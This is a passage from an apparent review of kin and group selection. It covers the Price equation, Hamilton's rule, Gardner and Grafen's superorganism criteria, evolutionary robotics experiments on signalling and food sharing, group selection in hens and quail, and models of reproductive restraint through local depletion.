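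In the two-colony example, restraint reduces an agent's offspring by 0.5 but raises its colony's restrained share by a tenth, which adds back 0.2, for a net loss of 0.3. Each of the nine colony-mates also gains 0.2, so B is 1.8. On average, 64.4 per cent of a restrained agent's colony-mates are restrained, compared with 35.6 per cent of an unrestrained agent's, so R is 0.289. RB is therefore 0.52, which exceeds the net loss by 0.22. Dividing this difference by the average fitness of 2.25 and multiplying by the trait's variance of 0.25 again gives +0.024.

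In the ten-player public goods game, B is 2.7 and C is 0.7, which gives the threshold of about 0.26 from the previous section. Suppose each group of ten is made up of families of equal size, drawn at random from a large population, and the members of a family are identical. The Price equation and Hamilton's rule then give the following results, before we multiply by the variance of the trait and divide by average fitness.

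| Make-up of each group | R | 2.7R − 0.7 | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated players | 0 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Five pairs | 0.11 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Two families of five | 0.44 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| One family of ten | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the result from Hamilton's rule. Fewer, larger families make group-mates more alike, which raises relatedness and shifts variation from within groups to between them.

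### Two descriptions of one process

Because of this agreement, many theorists regard kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process. Gardner derives both from the covariance between trait and fitness across the whole population. The kin selection approach splits this covariance into the effects of an agent's own trait and of its partners' traits, while the group selection approach splits it into differences between groups and within them. He concludes that biologists spent decades arguing "largely over nothing". Hamilton's rule holds even when the effects of different genes don't simply add together, because its costs and benefits are the slopes of a best-fitting line.

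The 2016 review *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* gives a practical reason why the two approaches match. Both need assortment, the tendency of agents with the same rule to meet. An altruist that spends its effort on a non-altruist does not help altruism spread, even if the two share almost all their other genes.

The same review notes that a growing number of researchers dispute the equivalence. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection, 68 of which discussed the equivalence. Of these, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 3 rejected it, and 53 accepted it only with restrictions. Many of the restrictions concern causes, because two formulas can give the same total even though one may better explain why agents succeeded or failed.

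### When colonies differ but nothing social is happening

Suppose colony A has eight sharp-sighted agents and colony B has two. Sharp-sighted agents leave two offspring each and the others leave one, regardless of their neighbours. The Price equation gives a between-colony part of +0.060, the same as in the restraint example, and a within-colony part of +0.107. Yet no agent affects any other, and colony A does better only because more of its members see well.

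An alternative method, contextual analysis, deals with this by separately estimating how an agent's fitness depends on its own trait and on its colony's average. For eyesight, the colony part is zero. For restraint, the colony part is +0.080 and the individual part is −0.056, which again add up to +0.024.

Contextual analysis also has a weakness. Suppose limited space allows each colony exactly ten offspring. A sharp-sighted agent then leaves 1.11 offspring in colony A and 1.67 in colony B, where it has fewer sharp-sighted rivals. Contextual analysis indicates group selection against good eyesight, although both colonies produce the same number of offspring. In *Group Selection*, Gardner (2017) recommends treating the two methods as complementary.

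Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, keep Price's distinction but restrict what counts as a group. They argue that herds of fast and slow zebras are not groups with respect to speed if each animal's fitness depends only on its own speed. Before treating a simulation's between-colony term as evidence of colony-level selection, researchers need to check that the trait being measured in one colony member affects the fitness of others in the colony.

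### Group selection and group adaptation

In the family table, selection between groups favours giving even when the players are strangers, but giving still declines. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, distinguish this group selection, which is the between-colony term of the Price equation, from group adaptation, which is colony-level optimisation. They call a colony that shows group adaptation a superorganism.

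A feature can benefit the whole without being a group adaptation, as with Wilson's beaver dams. A group adaptation can also fall short of the best possible design because selection has not had enough time.

Gardner and Grafen make colony-level optimisation precise with the optimisation program, a tool from economics that specifies an agent, its possible strategies and a quantity to maximise. The colony is the agent, its physical and behavioural features are its strategy, and its expected reproductive success is the quantity. Gardner and Grafen then ask whether six links hold between this program and the spread of genes. In a simulation, heritable rules take the place of genes.

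| Link | Clonal colonies | Competition fully repressed | Other colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all colonies are optimal, no rule is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. If all colonies are optimal, selection favours no rare new rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. If all colonies are equally suboptimal, no rule is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. If all colonies are equally suboptimal, selection favours at least one rare new rule | Yes | No | No |
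| 5. If colonies differ in optimality, each rule changes by its covariance with colony fitness | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. If no rule is changing and selection would favour no new one, all colonies are optimal | Yes | No | No |

All members of a clonal colony carry the same rules, so there is no variation within the colony for selection to act on. Where competition is fully repressed, members may carry different rules but have the same expected reproductive success, as they would if a fair lottery determined the colony's only breeder. The within-colony term is zero in both cases.

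Link 4 fails under repression because improving a colony may require several members with the same new rule. Suppose a defence works only if at least two agents use it. A single mutant in a mixed colony achieves nothing, so the rule cannot start to spread. In a clonal colony, every member of the mutant's colony carries the rule from the start. Link 6 depends on link 4, so it also fails.

The restraint example shows how link 2 fails in other colonies. A colony of ten does best when all its members are restrained, and each then leaves three offspring. But a single unrestrained newcomer leaves 1.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.3, so selection favours the newcomer even though every colony was optimal. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that selection is certain to improve average colony fitness only if there is no selection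 within colonies.

No real species meets this condition perfectly. Gardner and Grafen regard group adaptation as a reasonable approximation where within-colony selection is negligible. One of their examples is the honey bee, whose workers police one another's attempts to breed.

### Why sterility is not the test

Gardner and Grafen argue that sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism, though biologists have often treated them as its hallmark. Workers need not be sterile, because a clonal colony satisfies all six links even if every member breeds. Sterility is also not enough, because sterile workers can still be in conflict with others in the colony, for instance over how many males and females to raise. A simulation that evolves sterile agents has therefore not necessarily evolved a superorganism.

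### One breeding queen

Gardner and Grafen's model treats colony members as interchangeable, so it leaves out the insect colonies that biologists first called superorganisms. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to colonies with one breeding queen and sterile workers. Only the queen passes on rules, so the change in any rule is the covariance between colony fitness and the queen's value for that rule, with no within-colony term.

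If the queen's rules alone determine what the colony is like, all six links hold. The workers are then effectively an extension of the queen's body. The links also hold if the workers' rules determine the colony's features, or if queen and workers share control, but relatedness then becomes important. When workers are in control, the change in a rule is

ΔP = βRV

where β is how strongly colony fitness rises with the workers' value for the rule, R is the relatedness between queen and workers, and V is the variance among queens.

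Suppose that relative fitness is 0.2 higher in a colony whose workers all carry a rule than in one where none do, and that half the queens carry it, so V is 0.25. The rule's share rises by 0.025 per generation if R is 0.5 and by 0.005 if R is 0.1. If R is zero, the share does not change, however much the rule helps the colony. Because the workers are sterile, selection can act on their rules only if the queen tends to carry copies. Link 5 still holds trivially when R is zero, because the predicted and actual changes are both zero. If R were negative, a rule that helped the colony would decline.

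Low relatedness therefore slows selection on workers' rules without changing its direction. Twyman and Gardner use this to help explain why queens in many species evolved to mate with several males after sterile castes were established. Multiple mating lowers relatedness, but it can give the colony a larger workforce. Their model does not address how sterile castes originated. The known cases all began in lineages whose queens mated with one male, so relatedness was high.

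If workers can breed, selection acts within the colony again and all six links fail. A rule that makes workers divert food to their own eggs can then spread even as the colony's output falls. This is a serious limitation, because workers in many species of ants, bees and wasps can lay male eggs, and many ant colonies have several queens. Biologists have found colonies where one queen does all the breeding only in some stingless bees and some ants.

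### Disputes over the six links

In *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha and Paternotte (2012) accept the general approach but question which colonies pass the test. On link 4, they point out that Grafen's earlier work on individual organisms assumed that a mutant could have any possible design, even one that required several mutations at once. If we allow the same assumption for colonies, with several members mutating together, link 4 also holds under repression. Twyman and Gardner reach a similar position by introducing whole variant colonies, which might migrate from elsewhere, instead of single mutants. They suggest this could restore all six links for repressed colonies.

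Okasha and Paternotte also find an ambiguity in the idea that no rule is expected to change. It could refer only to rules present in the population, or to any rule that agents might conceivably carry. Suppose some members of a clonal colony are fitter because they get more food. No existing rule can spread inside the colony, since all members carry the same ones, but a hypothetical harmless marker carried only by the well-fed agents would spread. On the broader reading, clonality alone therefore fails links 1 and 3, whereas repression satisfies both.

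On the narrower reading, repression does not satisfy link 5. For example, if colonies are of types AAAA, BBBB and AABB, colony-mates always have equal fitness, and the mixed colonies are the fittest, A and B can remain equally common even though colonies differ in fitness. Okasha and Paternotte prove that, on the broader reading and with their assumption about mutants, all the links hold exactly when members of the same colony have equal fitness.

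Okasha and Paternotte also worry that the links can hold for the wrong reason. Clonal aphids that never interact may satisfy all of them, even though no trait of the group evolved because it helped the group. They propose asking what would happen if some members of each colony carried a different rule. If an agent's own rule then affected its fitness directly, the members' fitness was originally equal because they were identical, not because some mechanism repressed competition. With real insects this is mostly a thought experiment, but a programmer can change some agents' rules and run the simulation again.

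Gardner and Grafen had already accepted that between-colony selection has no special connection with social behaviour. They would count non-social traits such as eyesight, and they define group selection as the part of the change that drives group adaptation. Gardner adds that contextual analysis does not capture group selection in the traditional sense, because it still measures the fitness of individuals. Okasha and Paternotte's distinction remains useful for working out why a trait evolved, which the links alone cannot establish.

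### Must selection inside the colony disappear?

Sober and Wilson object to the definition itself because they hold that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, which they call Williams' Principle, after George C. Williams. Gardner and Grafen hold that individuals are always adapted to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. On this view, altruism in clonal groups is an individual adaptation as well as a group one, even though all the selection took place between groups. Sober and Wilson see no reason to have two labels if one of them always applies.

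Part of this disagreement is about the term "individual selection". Sober and Wilson use it to mean selection within groups. Gardner points out that it could equally mean the whole covariance between individuals' traits and their fitness. In that sense there is individual selection in clonal groups too, because altruists leave more offspring on average than non-altruists in other groups.

Sober and Wilson also reject the requirement that within-group selection disappear. They call altruism a group adaptation if between-group selection makes nearly everyone an altruist, even if some selection within groups opposed it. This reasonably describes how one trait evolved, but Gardner and Grafen set a stricter standard, under which one could predict any of a colony's traits by asking what would maximise its reproductive success. A simulation in which restraint wins can meet Sober and Wilson's definition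 but not Gardner and Grafen's, because another trait in the same colonies might evolve to benefit individuals at the colony's expense.

The two sides also disagree about policing. Gardner and Grafen argue that it cannot be a group adaptation, because a colony becomes a superorganism only after policing has repressed competition. They explain policing by honey bee workers through the workers' own inclusive fitness, which need not match the colony's interests. Sober and Wilson reply that selection between groups can operate before any superorganism exists, so it could favour policing that lowers the fitness of the individuals doing it but benefits the group. Their reply is convincing about group selection. Gardner and Grafen's argument shows that colony-level optimisation cannot explain how policing first appeared, but it does not rule out that selection between colonies contributed.

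## Selecting parents by colony score or by individual score: the robot experiments

After a simulation has finished, a researcher can use the Price equation to work out how much selection took place between colonies. It is more direct to choose the level of selection in advance, run the same simulation in several ways and compare what evolves. Dario Floreano, Laurent Keller and their colleagues in Lausanne did this with foraging robots, using imposed selection throughout.

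### From genome to parents

The robots in Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, have two tracks for driving, a camera that sees in all directions, sensors facing the floor and a ring that can shine blue. A small neural network links the sensors to the tracks and the light. Two of its ten inputs register recent contact with food or poison. The other eight measure the red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Two of its three outputs drive the tracks, and the third turns on the blue light when it is above zero. Each output is

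output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

where the x values are the inputs, the w values are connection weights, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The robot's genome is a string of 240 bits that sets the 30 weights, with eight bits for each.

A large positive weight between the food sensor and the light makes a robot shine while it feeds. The weights between the blue inputs and the tracks determine whether it steers towards blue light or away from it. A signal is useful only if the two kinds of weight are compatible, and all of these weights were random in the first generation.

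Each generation had 100 colonies of ten robots. In every 50-millisecond step, a robot gained a point if it was on the food and lost one if it was on the poison. A colony's score was the average of its members' scores. After ten one-minute trials, the program selected 200 of the 1,000 robots as possible parents. Under individual selection, it took the 200 robots with the highest scores, whichever colony they came from. Under colony selection, it took all the robots in the 20 best colonies, even those with low scores.

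Floreano and colleagues varied relatedness separately from the kind of selection. To get a relatedness of 1, the program made 100 new genomes and copied each one ten times, so every colony consisted of clones. To get a relatedness of 0, it made 1,000 different genomes and distributed them among the colonies at random. Crossing the two kinds of colony with the two kinds of selection gave four treatments. Each treatment had 20 independent lines, each run for 500 generations.

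Three of the treatments prevent selection within colonies in one of the two ways Gardner and Grafen describe. Clones' scores differ only through luck, such as where they start, and colony selection gives every member of a colony the same chance of becoming a parent. Only individual selection among strangers lets a robot spread its genome by outscoring its colony-mates.

### Blue lights near food and poison

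The robots foraged in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only by the colour of the floor within 25 centimetres. The food never ran out, but only eight of the ten robots could fit around it, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that lit up beside the food therefore helped others to find it at the risk of losing its own place, although producing light did not itself lower its score.

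For comparison, Floreano and colleagues also evolved colonies whose blue lights did not work.

| | Clones, colony selection | Clones, individual selection | Strangers, colony selection | Strangers, individual selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony score without lights | Highest | Middle | Lowest | Middle |
| Effect of working lights on colony score | Increase | Increase | Increase | Decrease |
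| Time spent signalling on poison, in lines that signalled poison | 82.3% | 18.3% | 24.0% | – |
| Lines that switched from poison signals to food signals in the last 200 generations | 0 | 3 | 1 | – |

Colony selection among unrelated robots did worst without lights because it is a poor way to find good foragers. If the robots' scores are independent, a robot that scores d points above average raises the average of its ten-member colony by only d/10. The standard deviation of colony averages is also smaller than that of individual scores, by a factor of √10. Relative to that variation, the robot's advantage is only 1/√10, or about a third, as large as under individual selection. As a result, colony-mates' scores often keep good robots from being selected and let bad ones through.

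Two systems of communication evolved among clones under colony selection. In 12 of the 20 lines, robots lit up mainly near the food and were attracted to blue light. In the other eight, they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 (standard deviation 29.5) against 197.0 (16.8) for signalling poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because robots can keep signalling while they feed, and because their blue lights remain visible when a crowd hides the red light of the food.

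None of the eight poison-signalling lines moved to the better system in the last 200 generations. Switching requires two changes together, because either one alone makes the colony worse. A mutant clone colony that lit up at the food would drive its own members away, and one that was attracted to blue would gather at the poison. So two lines in five ended up with an inferior design even with clones and colony selection, the conditions most favourable to colony-level optimisation.

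Lights reduced the colony's score only when robots were selected individually and grouped with unrelated robots. In all 20 of these lines, the robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 lines they were still attracted to blue light, so the signals led other robots away from the food. Floreano and colleagues propose that the attraction evolved first. Early robots lit up at random, but more of them gathered at the food, so blue light roughly indicated where the food was. In a separate experiment that forced robots to light up at random, attraction to blue evolved. Once robots followed blue light, a robot that lit up away from the food faced less competition when it fed. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this account.

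Individual selection still produced helpful signals when colony-mates were clones. The program did not use the colony's score in that treatment, but robots that found food through a signal had the same genome as the robot that gave it.

### How relatedness affects the reliability of signals

A follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, used only individual selection and compared five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1. Each level had 30 independent populations of 100 colonies. Each colony had eight robots, but only six could fit at the food.

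To measure reliability, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue light and recorded how often the food lay in each. If these fractions are w₁ to w₄, the uncertainty about where the food is, known as Shannon entropy, is

H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + w₃ ln w₃ + w₄ ln w₄)

Reliability is then R = (1.39 − H)/1.39, where 1.39 is the entropy when all four fractions are equal. If the food lies in the bluest quarter 70 per cent of the time and in each of the others 10 per cent of the time, H is 0.94 and R is 0.32. R is 0 when blue light carries no information about the food and 1 when it always indicates the same quarter. Because R measures how informative the light is, not how attractive, it can also be high if the food is reliably where there is *least* blue light.

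Signal reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and colonies with more reliable signals scored higher (0.84). Mitri and colleagues also evolved robots that could not see blue light. In these robots, relatedness had no significant effect on the score, which is good evidence that relatedness improved foraging through the signals.

Unrelated robots that could see the light did worse than unrelated robots that could not, and their signals were less reliable. Robots gave away information through their lights when they gathered at the food. Selection removed that information when other robots could see the light, but not when they couldn't, because the lights then had no influence on them.

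The relationship between signalling and performance depended on relatedness. At a relatedness of 0, populations whose robots lit up more often had lower scores (a correlation of −0.49), while at a relatedness of 1 they had higher scores (0.88). Using the number of signals to measure cooperation would therefore have been misleading for unrelated colonies.

### Which colonies did best at which task

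Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested the same four combinations on tasks that needed different amounts of cooperation. Ten robots, each two centimetres wide, pushed tokens towards a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large one took at least two robots. Each run lasted 300 generations of 100 colonies, with 20 runs of each combination for each task. Each "mixed" colony contained ten different genomes.

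| | Small tokens | Large tokens | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the arena | 6 small | 4 large | 6 small, 4 large |
| Points per token | 1 to the robot that moved it | 1 to every colony member | As in the other two tasks |
| Highest colony scores | Mixed colonies, individual selection | Clones, either kind of selection | Clones, either kind of selection |
| Lowest colony scores | Mixed colonies, colony selection | Mixed colonies, either kind of selection | Mixed colonies, either kind of selection |

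Individual selection of mixed colonies performed best in the small-token task, where robots did not need to cooperate, because it could try more genomes. A hundred mixed colonies contain 1,000 genomes, whereas a hundred clone colonies contain only 100, each tested ten times. When Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of colony the same number of genomes and the same number of tests per genome, the advantage disappeared. Colony selection of mixed colonies remained the worst, because each genome's score still depended partly on the other robots in its colony.

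Clones scored up to 70 per cent higher than mixed colonies in the large-token task, even though cooperating carried no penalty there. Mixed colonies did worse partly because all ten members received a point however little they had done, so a robot's score did not reflect how useful it had been. Waibel and colleagues then tried giving five points only to each of the two robots that moved a token. With this scoring, individual selection beat colony selection in mixed colonies, but clones still did better than both. This may be because a robot in a mixed colony has to coordinate with nine different kinds of partner, and with new ones every generation.

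When both small and large tokens were present, individual selection of mixed colonies produced robots that collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones. A large token was worth ten points to the colony and a small one was worth one, so this was a component tragedy as Rankin and colleagues describe it. In another experiment, the robots that moved a large token each received five of its ten points for the first 300 generations, and mixed colonies evolved to prefer large tokens. The program then split the ten points equally among all colony members. By generation 500, the robots preferred small tokens and the colony's score had fallen.

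Waibel and colleagues call moving large tokens altruistic because a robot that collects small ones ends up ahead of its colony-mates. Wilson judges acts the same way. But the program chose parents from all 1,000 robots, so selection depended on a robot's own total, and helping to move a large token still earned it a point, the same as moving a small one alone. The disadvantage of large tokens was probably lost time, because a robot had to wait at one for a partner. If it moved small tokens instead, it would still receive its share of the points for any large ones that others moved.

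### Food sharing as a test of Hamilton's rule

The comparisons so far show that relatedness matters, but not how much is needed for a costly act to evolve. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set exact values for the cost and benefit. Each population had 200 colonies of eight robots, which pushed food items to a wall. A third output of the neural network determined whether a robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot that kept the reward received c points, while one that shared it received nothing and the other seven received b/7 points each. Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when relatedness, r, is greater than c/b.

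The program produced intermediate relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions. If a colony has seven copies of one genome and one of another, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pick a robot and then a colony-mate. The two are clones in 7 × 6 = 42 of these, so r is about 0.75. Proportions of 6:1:1 give about 0.54, and proportions of 3:3:2 give about 0.25. Waibel and colleagues combined five values of r with five values of c/b. They evolved 20 populations for 500 generations at each combination, for a total of 500 populations.

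Sharing became common in every combination where r exceeded c/b and rare wherever r was lower. Even with c/b at 0.01, when robots lost almost nothing by sharing, unrelated robots hardly shared. When r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither choice, so populations drifted in different directions. On average, their robots still shared about half of their items, as they had at the start. A standardised measure of the variation between populations was 0.204 in these combinations, compared with 0.018 where r was higher and 0.015 where it was lower.

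The experiment tested only five values of r, so it could locate the switch only to within about a quarter on either side. The drift at the predicted point is more precise evidence, because sharing would have steadily risen or fallen there if the true threshold were elsewhere.

Textbook derivations of the rule often assume that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. Neither assumption was true of the robots, but the rule's predictions still held. In one set of tests on 4,000 robots, 40 per cent of single mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter. In about 59 per cent of robots, the effect of one mutation depended on whether another was present.

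But the rule was unlikely to fail under this design. Costs and benefits were additive, no robot could direct its gifts to its own clones, and each robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its points. Under these conditions, the rule follows mathematically from how the points are distributed. The experiment therefore tested whether evolution could reach the predicted behaviour through 33 genes with complex interactions, and the robots did evolve it. It was a weaker test of whether the simple form of the rule should hold for animals, whose costs and benefits are seldom additive.

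### From points to offspring

A program can convert points into offspring in several ways. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2014), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, compared five of them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator loses C points and gives its partner B points, with B larger than C. Adding C to every score prevents negative values. A cooperator then scores B with another cooperator and 0 with a defector, while a defector scores B + C with a cooperator and C with another defector. With probability r, an individual's partner has the same strategy, and otherwise the partner is a random member of the population.

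| Method of choosing parents | Rare cooperators spread if | Rare defectors spread if |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to points | r > C/B | r < C/B |
| In proportion to rank | r > 1/2 | r < 1/2 |
| Equally among the top fraction t | r > t | r < 1 − t |
| In proportion to points among the top fraction t | r > tC/B | r < 1 − tB/(B + C) |
| Best of s individuals picked at random | r > 1/s | r < 1 − 1/s |

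The thresholds follow from the average number of offspring a rare cooperator leaves. When cooperators are rare, almost all individuals are defectors with C points. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r and scores B, which puts it near the top of the population. Otherwise it almost always scores 0. If parents come equally from the top fraction t, each leaves 1/t offspring on average. A rare cooperator therefore leaves r/t offspring on average, which is more than one when r is above t. The size of B makes no difference as long as it exceeds C, because any score above C is enough to reach the top.

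Suppose B is 5, C is 1 and r is 0.3. The outcome then depends on how parents are chosen. If they are chosen in proportion to points, cooperation takes over, because 0.3 is above 1/5. If they are drawn equally from the top half, defection takes over, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If they are drawn equally from the top fifth, cooperators and defectors each spread when rare, so they coexist. Lichocki and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulated populations of 1,000 and found close agreement, apart from small shifts caused by mutation.

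All of this is consistent with Hamilton's rule, whose costs and benefits are measured in offspring. But a researcher needs to know how the program converts points into offspring before using points in the rule. The food-sharing experiment by Waibel and colleagues used the proportional method, so points could stand in for offspring. The signalling experiments took parents equally from the top fifth, so a given advantage in feeding time would not have brought a proportional advantage in offspring. The thresholds in the table do not apply directly to the signalling experiments, because their robots were not playing a pairwise game.

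A cut-off can also make individual and colony selection differ among clones. Suppose only robots with at least 300 points become parents. Half of one genome's copies score 350 and half score 100, while every copy of another genome scores 280. Individual selection takes parents only from the first colony, although the second has the higher average. Under the proportional method, a clone colony's chance of supplying a parent depends only on its total score, so the two levels of selection are equivalent. This difference between the methods could explain why clones did better under colony selection in the signalling experiment's controls, while Waibel and colleagues found no difference in their token tasks. But they also tried a cut-off at the top 30 per cent and again found no difference, so the effect must depend on the task.

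### Muir's hens and quail

Animal breeders also choose whether to select for individual or group output. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the successful line of hens mentioned in the first section. Muir housed each cockerel's daughters in a shared cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole.

| Selected line, in shared cages | At first | After selection |
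|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The mortality figures are for generations 2 and 6. Most of the extra eggs came from better survival, which roughly doubled, while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. By generation 6, mortality was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1 per cent), with no cage-mates to attack them. That comparison can't show whether conditions in the shared cages also improved over the years. But better conditions are unlikely to explain the whole change, because individual selection from the same original stock made survival worse.

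Muir's groups were also families of hens with the same father and different mothers, which gives a relatedness of about 0.25. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of group selection from those of relatedness. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, came closer to separating them. They bred quail for body weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage sharing a feeding trough 15 centimetres long. In one line, cage-mates had the same father, and in the other they all had different fathers. Birds that died before weighing, mostly through fighting or pecking, counted as weighing nothing.

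Parents in both lines were chosen by the same statistical method, based on the weights of each bird and its relatives. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the cages of strangers. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the cages of strangers. The family cages also changed what the method measured, because a bird's relatives were its cage-mates and its estimate partly included the performance of its cage.

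Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain why family cages make such a difference. An animal's genes have a direct effect on its own output, A_D, and a social effect on the output of each of its n − 1 cage-mates, A_S. Their total effect on the population is

A_T = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

If a hen's genes add ten eggs to her own output but take two from each of eight cage-mates, their total effect is 10 − 16 = −6. Individual selection among strangers favours her anyway. Under individual selection, the improvement per generation is proportional to

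[rV_T + (1 − r)(V_D + (n − 1)K)] / s

where V_T and V_D are the variances of the total and direct effects, K is the covariance between direct and social effects, and s is the standard deviation of individual output. K is negative when the genes that help an animal tend to harm its cage-mates. Among strangers, r is zero and only the second term counts, so selection makes the population worse if K is below −V_D/(n − 1).

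The quail had a V_D of 24.6, a V_T of about 223 and a K of −1.2, which was not far above the reversal point of −1.64. The expression in square brackets is therefore 6.6 for strangers and about 61 for half-siblings. Because s is also somewhat larger in family cages, dividing by it leaves an expected improvement about eight times as large with half-siblings as with strangers. The tenfold difference in the quail is similar, although their selection method was not purely individual.

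Group selection avoids the reversal even when group members are unrelated, but Ellen and colleagues note that it is efficient only when they are sufficiently related. The output of an unrelated group is weak evidence about any one member, which is also why colony selection of unrelated robots was slow. Choosing whole families increases inbreeding because fewer families contribute to the next generation, a problem the robots' designers could ignore. Muir and colleagues calculated that giving the group component 20 per cent of the weight would achieve nearly the best possible response, with less inbreeding than pure group selection.

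### What an imposed level of selection can establish

The experimenters controlled relatedness and the choice of parents in the robot experiments, which makes the effects of both easier to identify than in an analysis of a finished population. If helpful signals and clones had only occurred together in one simulation, either might have led to the other, or a third factor might have produced both. Each treatment also had 20 or 30 independent lines, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

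Because of the same control, the experiments cannot show that colony selection would arise or be strong enough without an experimenter. Under colony selection among strangers, the program guaranteed that a robot that pushed its colony-mates off the food had no more offspring than they did. If no program chose the parents, something else would have to remove the advantage of pushing, such as the policing by honey bee workers.

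Individual selection among clones is closer to endogenous selection, since robots became parents through their own scores. But the program still supplied the clones and determined where they competed. Robots interacted within their colony but competed for parenthood with the whole population, so a robot that gave food to one clone did not thereby displace another. If every colony had received the same number of places in the next generation, a colony of generous clones would have had no advantage over a colony of selfish ones. Animals whose relatives stay nearby can have both more kin to help and more kin to displace.

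Whether cooperation evolved without explicit incentives also depends on the points system. Floreano and colleagues gave no points for signalling, and under individual selection they gave no credit for a colony-mate's success either. The large tokens, by contrast, were worth points to every member of the colony, so the score directly rewarded cooperation. The scoring rules could not evolve in either case, unlike the reward functions that some learning agents inherit.

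The robots also could not deplete their food source. Every generation had the same number of robots, and no robot controlled how often it bred or when it died. These experiments are therefore strong evidence about sharing information and food, but they cannot test whether agents would evolve to breed less or die earlier.

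## Local depletion: how slower breeding and shorter lives can evolve

Unlike the robots, the agents on Stevenson's grid could use up their food, but the fastest breeders still took over. Restraint can still evolve without an experimenter choosing the parents if a greedy agent mainly harms its own descendants. That requires offspring to settle close to their parents and food to return slowly where it has run out.

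### How a greedy lineage runs out of food

*The Evolution of Reproductive Restraint Through Social Communication* (2004), by Justin Werfel and Yaneer Bar-Yam, uses a model with both features. Each site on its grid is empty, holds prey, or holds a predator together with prey. According to a page of animations from the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), at each time step prey may spread into neighbouring empty sites, and predators may place offspring on neighbouring sites that hold prey. A predator may also kill off all the prey on its own site, and then it dies too. Offspring inherit their parent's breeding rate, sometimes with a small change.

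In the notation of Werfel's later papers, g is the chance per step that prey spreads into a given empty neighbour, p is the chance that a predator breeds into a given neighbouring prey site, and v is the chance that a predator exhausts its own site. An empty site regains prey with probability

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

where n is the number of its four neighbours that hold prey and no predator. With g at 0.05, this is 18.5 per cent if all four neighbours hold free prey, 5 per cent if one does, and zero if none do. A large stripped area can therefore refill only from its edges.

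A lineage that breeds as fast as it can fills every prey site around it until its members form a solid block. Predators inside the block cannot breed, because no site next to them holds free prey. With v at 0.05, half the sites in the block lose their prey within 14 steps and nine-tenths within 45, and these sites stay empty as long as they have no free prey beside them. The lineage can continue only at the block's edge, and it disappears if the prey there run out too. NECSI's animation colours fast breeders bright red, and the bright patches spread quickly, use up the prey around them and vanish.

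A slower-breeding lineage leaves some prey sites between its members free of predators. Prey spread from these sites into empty ones, so the lineage's offspring keep finding places to live. When a cluster of fast breeders starves, prey spread back into the gap it left. The surviving predators next to the gap are mostly slow breeders, and their offspring move in.

### Why mixing removes the effect

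Suppose instead that offspring can land anywhere and every agent draws on the same average supply of food. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2017), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, worked out this case for a version of the model in which agents can also die of an internal cause, with probability q per step. If n_R is the fraction of sites with free food, each agent produces n_R × p offspring per step on average and dies with probability v + q. The population is steady when the two are equal, which gives

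n_R = (v + q)/p

A newcomer spreads if its (v + q)/p is lower than the residents', because it can grow on an amount of food that only just sustains the residents. Selection in a mixed population therefore always favours faster breeding and longer life.

For example, let v be 0.05, and let the residents have a p of 1 and a q of 0.185. They keep free food at 23.5 per cent of sites. A newcomer with the same p and a q of zero needs only 5 per cent, so it leaves an average of 0.235/0.05 = 4.7 offspring in its lifetime, while each resident leaves an average of one. As the newcomer's descendants multiply, free food falls towards 5 per cent for both types, which is too little to sustain the residents. When Werfel and colleagues let p and q evolve in a mixed simulation, p rose to its maximum of 1 and q fell to zero.

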